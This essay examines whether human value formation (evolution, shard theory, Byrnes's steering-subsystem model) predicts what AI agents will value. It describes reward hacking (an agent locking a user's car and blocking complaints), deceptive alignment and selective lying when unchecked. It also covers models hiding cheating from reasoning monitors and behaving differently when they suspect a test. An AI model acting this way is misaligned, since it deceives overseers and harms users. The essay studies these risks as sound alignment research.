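Natural selection favoured genes that led to more copies of themselves. People who enjoyed sex, sweet food and the company of their children tended to leave more descendants, so those desires spread. Contraception later let people have sex without having children. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, treat this as a warning about training. In *A lot of people want kids*, part of the book's online supplement, they point out that sperm banks pay their donors, whereas men who cared mainly about spreading their genes would pay to donate.

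Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that the mismatch was small at first. A taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily, and it became a serious problem only when people could make foods like Oreos. By analogy, an AI that behaves helpfully today may have slightly different goals from the ones its trainers intended, and the difference may start to matter only when the AI has many more options.

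One reply is that many people still want children, and there are more than eight billion of us. Yudkowsky and Soares respond by imagining that doctors could replace all the DNA in a child's cells with something else that prevented every disease and left the child's personality unchanged. They expect most parents would eventually agree to it, which would show that parents care about children and not genes.

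Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give a more general version of the argument. A bottle cap keeps water in without searching for ways to do so. A trained network might also do its job without searching, or it might search through possible plans for ones that score well on an objective of its own, in which case they call it a mesa-optimiser. Its objective only has to produce good results in training, so it can differ from the one its trainers used. They give evolution and the human brain as an example of such a mismatch, though they say in a footnote that they don't expect the analogy to withstand intense scrutiny. They offer it partly as an existence proof, which can show that a mismatch is possible but not how likely it is.

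### Did evolution train anybody?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks the analogy with evolution fails. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) is mainly about whether AI abilities will suddenly jump, but Pope extended the argument to values in the discussion that followed. He argues that evolution supplied the brain's rewards, but each person learns from their own life. Someone eats ice cream, finds it rewarding and eats more of it, which is what reinforcement should produce. This person learned in a modern city, with rewards that evolved on the savannah, so they are not like an agent trained in one environment and then moved to another.

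Evolution also couldn't adjust a brain's rewards while the brain was learning. Pope estimates that a brain goes through billions of learning steps for each small change that selection makes to the genome. But developers can watch what an agent does and change its rewards the same day.

The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin are evidence on both sides. Their mismatch between reward and goal arose in one ordinary training run, with no genome involved, so it doesn't require evolution's unusual arrangement. But the researchers largely fixed the problem by moving the coin in 2% of the levels, a kind of correction evolution can't make.

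*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares training to breeding because a breeder, like a trainer, has a purpose. In 1959 Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia, choosing the ones that were least afraid of people. Within ten generations, nearly a fifth of the pups whimpered for human attention and licked the experimenters. Selecting for friendly behaviour seems to have produced foxes that liked people. But foxes don't know they are being bred, and Hubinger and colleagues worry about an agent that understands its training and behaves as its trainers want only because this serves some other goal.

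### Learning to value a friend

Shard theory, which Pope developed with Alex Turner, starts from what a person learns in one lifetime. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley research centre CHAI, gives the example of someone whose friend smiles. The smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit or tell a joke. After many such moments, the person has a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. Phil might have one shard that leads him to phone a friend who sounds unhappy and another that leads him to the biscuit tin. On this theory, his values are all of his shards together.

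*Shard Theory*, a later overview, applies the same account to artificial agents and aims to explain how the pattern of rewards in training determines what they value. The account is encouraging for developers because most people come to care about their friends, even though no gene contains the idea of a particular friend. Pope adds that human values must be values that reinforcement can produce, because reinforcement produced them. "Leave as many descendants as possible" would be much harder to teach, since the results arrive decades too late to serve as a reward.

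Children take on their families' values, but those values can fade when the children leave home. In 2005 Laura Koenig and colleagues asked adult male twins how religious they were and how religious they had been while growing up. Differences between families accounted for 56% of the variation in childhood but only 18% in adulthood, while the share due to genetic differences rose from 12% to 44%.

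Shard theory may also tie values too closely to particular contexts. In *Shard Theory*, ErisApprentice (2024) compares the theory with research in psychology and finds that it neglects top-down influences. For example, someone who becomes a vegetarian after reading a book changes what they order in restaurants and buy in shops without needing a separate reward in each place.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that a child's brain already contains much of what makes an upbringing work. In *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, they argue that how children respond to kindness or a lecture depends on the brains they were born with, and that the Soviet Union failed to raise perfectly selfless citizens because human nature isn't that flexible. *Human Values Are Contingent* suggests that empathy began as a shortcut for predicting other people. Our ancestors could use their own brains as a model,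 and they came to feel some of what they were modeling, which is why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. An AI doesn't have a similar brain to use as a model, so it has to learn about people some other way.

A language model does at least start with a vast record of how people think and feel. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI can imitate a drunk person without being drunk, which shows that imitating a trait need not produce it. But kindness may be easier to acquire by imitation than drunkenness, because an agent that treated people kindly in every situation would have most of what we want from a kind agent. It is hard to find out, though, whether an agent's kindness would extend to untested situations.

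### A learner with a built-in teacher

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of training. He compares a lifetime to a training run, and the genome to the program a researcher writes beforehand, which includes the reward function. But on this comparison, childhood is evidence only of what experience does to a learner with human rewards. For it to help predict a machine's values, somebody would have to write similar rewards for the machine.

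Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, starts with little useful knowledge and builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly innate and supplies the rewards. Squirrels and people have learning subsystems that are organised in much the same way, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other because their steering subsystems reward different things.

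The steering subsystem has no advance information about what a person will learn. Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire feels ashamed, but no innate circuit contains the idea of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that other circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to link such ideas to innate reactions. When someone tickles a baby, an innate circuit detects mild danger in a safe setting and triggers laughter. A Thought Assessor learns which patterns of activity in the cortex come before laughter. Years later, it can respond to a pun, which the innate circuit could never detect. A Thought Assessor works much like the critic in an actor-critic agent, except that the critic predicts only reward, while the brain may have hundreds or thousands of assessors predicting different reactions.

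Some evidence fits this division. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if most of the detailed instructions that evolved are there. Other researchers have identified cells in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and company rewarding. But nobody has traced a complete human social drive from an innate circuit to a learned idea, and the Thought Assessors are still a hypothesis.

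Byrnes has also rewritten the evolution story to avoid Pope's objection. He imagines a designer who gives humans sensible innate drives, watches them for a while in Africa 100,000 years ago, and returns today. People still like sweet things, but they also explore imaginary worlds on a screen and take drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. She trained them on exactly the rewards she chose, but they still surprised her because they kept inventing new situations. AI developers could supervise their agents much more closely than she did, though this may get harder if the agents start inventing things their developers don't understand.

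### Would measured rewards produce callous agents?

Silver and Sutton propose rewarding agents based on measurements and letting users adjust those rewards. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken into a single reward. If the user dislikes the results, their feedback changes how the network combines these measurements. The agent could then learn mostly from measurements, with a little human feedback to guide it.

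Byrnes responded in April 2025 that changing the mixture won't help if every available mixture rewards something dangerous. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for every thousand steps the user walks and loses 1 for each complaint. Encouraging the user leads to 6,000 steps and a reward of 6. Locking the user's car leads to 12,000 steps and three complaints, for a reward of 9. The user's feedback then raises the penalty to 3 per complaint, so locking the car earns only 3. But if the agent locks the car and blocks the complaint form, it earns 12, however large the penalty is.

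Byrnes expects such an agent to be callous. He describes someone with no social drives who watches a man queue for ice cream and learns that queuing leads to ice cream. Most people would also feel some pull to do as the man does, especially if they liked him. Byrnes thinks this pull comes from innate rewards, and a step count doesn't provide it. If cooperating serves the agent's goals 95% of the time, the agent will have no reason to cooperate the other 5%. Byrnes expects developers to be able to correct the bad behaviour they notice until an agent plans well enough to anticipate the correction and prepare for it. He doesn't apply the same argument to today's language models, whose behaviour he thinks comes mostly from imitating people.

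Several readers disagreed with Byrnes. One suggested that companies may have to solve reward hacking before they can build extremely capable agents, and so would already have the tools to prevent this. Another replied that the companies' fixes might work in every case they test and still fail in more extreme cases. A third thought reinforcement might produce a loose collection of attractions and aversions, as it seems to in people, instead of an agent that plans to get reward. Byrnes answered that an agent could be callous without ever thinking about reward.

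The longest exchange was about whether a clever agent would always end up seizing its own reward, as the litter robot could by pressing the button. The reader who raised this thought people avoid it only because evolution attached them to the real world. Byrnes replied, much as Turner does, that many people understand how addictive drugs work and still choose not to try them. He therefore thinks a safe reward function probably exists, though he doesn't claim to have found one.

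Byrnes has since tried to describe what such a reward would need. In July 2025 he argued that rewards based only on visible behaviour and its results teach an agent to avoid getting caught. He thinks human social rewards also depend on what a person is thinking about. That November he described two of them, one that makes other people's happiness or suffering matter to us and one that responds to the thought of their approval. In December he called for reward design to become its own research field.

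### What makes a comparison useful?

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that someone who had seen only human arms might expect a robot arm to need blood. Both arms can bend and lift, but neither ability requires blood. Similarly, a feature that people and agents share supports a prediction about values only if it helps cause those values. A difference between people and agents matters only if it changes one of the causes.

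**The source of reward** passes this test. In 2004 Miranda Lim and colleagues used a virus to increase the number of receptors for a hormone in part of the reward circuitry of male meadow voles, which don't normally form lasting pairs. The voles then preferred a familiar partner. So a change to innate circuitry can change what an animal becomes attached to, which supports Byrnes's view that upbringing alone won't give an agent human attachments. The biology is more complicated than one receptor, though, since a 2023 study found that prairie voles without the receptor for a related hormone still formed pairs.

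**The prior** also passes, at least for language models. In the experiments described earlier, models first trained on different documents about their principles learned different values from the same later training. Predictions based on an agent that starts from random weights may therefore not apply to one pretrained on human text, or vice versa.

Social dependence affects behaviour. In a 2002 experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, students contributed more to a shared fund when the others could pay to fine them. The experiment doesn't show whether depending on others makes people care about them. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems don't face the norms and institutions that constrain people. If those constraints are part of why people behave well, an agent with human values might still behave worse than a person.

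The length and order of experience matter for children. In a study that began in Bucharest in 2001, researchers randomly assigned young children from Romanian orphanages to foster care or to the usual care. At three and a half, about half of the fostered children had a secure attachment to a carer, compared with fewer than a fifth of the others, and children who moved before the age of two did better than those who moved later. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) similarly proposes building values into AI from the start of training and deliberately ordering its experiences. The Romanian study can't show whether that would work, because a child's brain changes with age in ways that a neural network doesn't.

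An agent can be copied, which has no human equivalent. Reputation may restrain an agent less if it runs as thousands of copies, because it may lose little when people stop trusting one of them. But developers can also test those copies repeatedly from the same starting point. If an agent lies once in 10,000 opportunities, 1,000 tests have about a 10% chance of catching a lie, while 50,000 tests have a 99% chance.

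Human evidence is weakest on the subject of power. Children acquire their values while they are much weaker than the adults around them, and they grow up to be about as powerful as everyone else. A few people have become dictators, but even they needed others to obey them. An agent that no longer needed people would be in a position no human has been in. Ordinary people's good behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how such an agent would act, whichever comparison we use.

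### Honesty when nobody is checking

A concrete test of these differences is whether an agent would report its own failure if nobody would otherwise find out. People are surprisingly honest in such cases. In a common experiment, participants roll a die in private and get more money for reporting a higher number. In 2019 Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond combined 90 such studies with more than 44,000 participants and found that people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

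Suppose an agent fails at 1,000 tasks in training. It gets 0 for admitting a failure, 1 for a lie that its trainers miss and −1 for a lie they catch. The trainers would catch a lie on 900 of the tasks. An agent that always admits failure scores 0, and one that always lies scores −800. But an agent that can tell which 100 tasks nobody will check, and lies only on those, scores 100. Catching 99% of lies would reduce its advantage over the agent that always admits failure to 10 points over 1,000 tasks, or 1% of a successful lie's reward per task. That is small, but the CoinRun agents learned to go for the coin from a loss of about the same size.

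The three positions differ on whether the agent would learn this selective honesty.

| Position | Why people are honest in private | Prediction for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Genes had room only for simple rules, and our ancestors had to seem honest before they could judge when lying was safe | It learns to lie when lying pays |
| Shard theory | Others rewarded honesty, which strengthened thoughts about telling the truth | It stays honest if training rarely rewarded lies |
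| Byrnes | An innate reward responds to imagined approval, even in private | It lies when lying pays, if reward on visible behaviour produced most of its behaviour |

*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that a genome can't hold a complete guide to when lying is safe, so making people who care about honesty was an easier solution. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts billions of weights directly and can store a huge number of exceptions. Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution as a model of training when it produces a mismatch, but stress the differences when it produces something good. By the test above, this can be reasonable, because they think selecting for outward results causes mismatches in both cases, while AI training lacks the small genome that favoured honesty. Whether they are right about the genome is an empirical question.

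Shard theory's prediction relies on Turner's point about the button. If the agent never considers whether anyone is checking, reward can't strengthen that consideration. A more capable agent is more likely to notice when it is being checked and when it isn't, so the prediction should become less reliable as agents improve, unless honesty is well established by then. Byrnes's prediction depends on how much of the agent's behaviour comes from reinforcement. He would expect a model that mostly imitates people to be roughly as honest as they are.

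### Experiments that could decide

Researchers could test the claim about genomes by training two groups of agents and giving both the reporting task with identical rewards. In one group, a small network would generate the weights of a larger one, as Shuvaev and Zador did. In the other, training would adjust every weight directly. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the agents with generated weights should be more honest when nobody is checking. If both groups lie equally often, the size of the genome probably isn't what made people honest.

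Researchers could test shard theory by varying when an agent becomes able to tell whether anyone is checking. One group of agents could learn honesty before getting this information, while the other has it from the start. If honesty becomes a lasting value, the first group should keep telling the truth for much longer, even when lying brings more reward. If both groups soon lie at the same rate, early reinforcement gives little protection. The same design would test the idea of raising a model in a planned order.

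Byrnes's view predicts that private honesty should decline as developers add more reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, even if their checks stay equally good. It also predicts that a reward based on an agent's thoughts could do better than one based only on its actions. The second prediction is harder to test, because an agent can learn to hide its thoughts. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning mentioned cheating, and it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

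In all these experiments, researchers have to convince the agent that nobody is watching while they observe it. That is easy with a small agent in a simulated world, but a language model that has read about such experiments may suspect a test and behave well for that reason. Researchers also cannot give the agent real power over its trainers, so they would have to estimate the effect of power from smaller changes, such as letting the agent switch off some of the checks.
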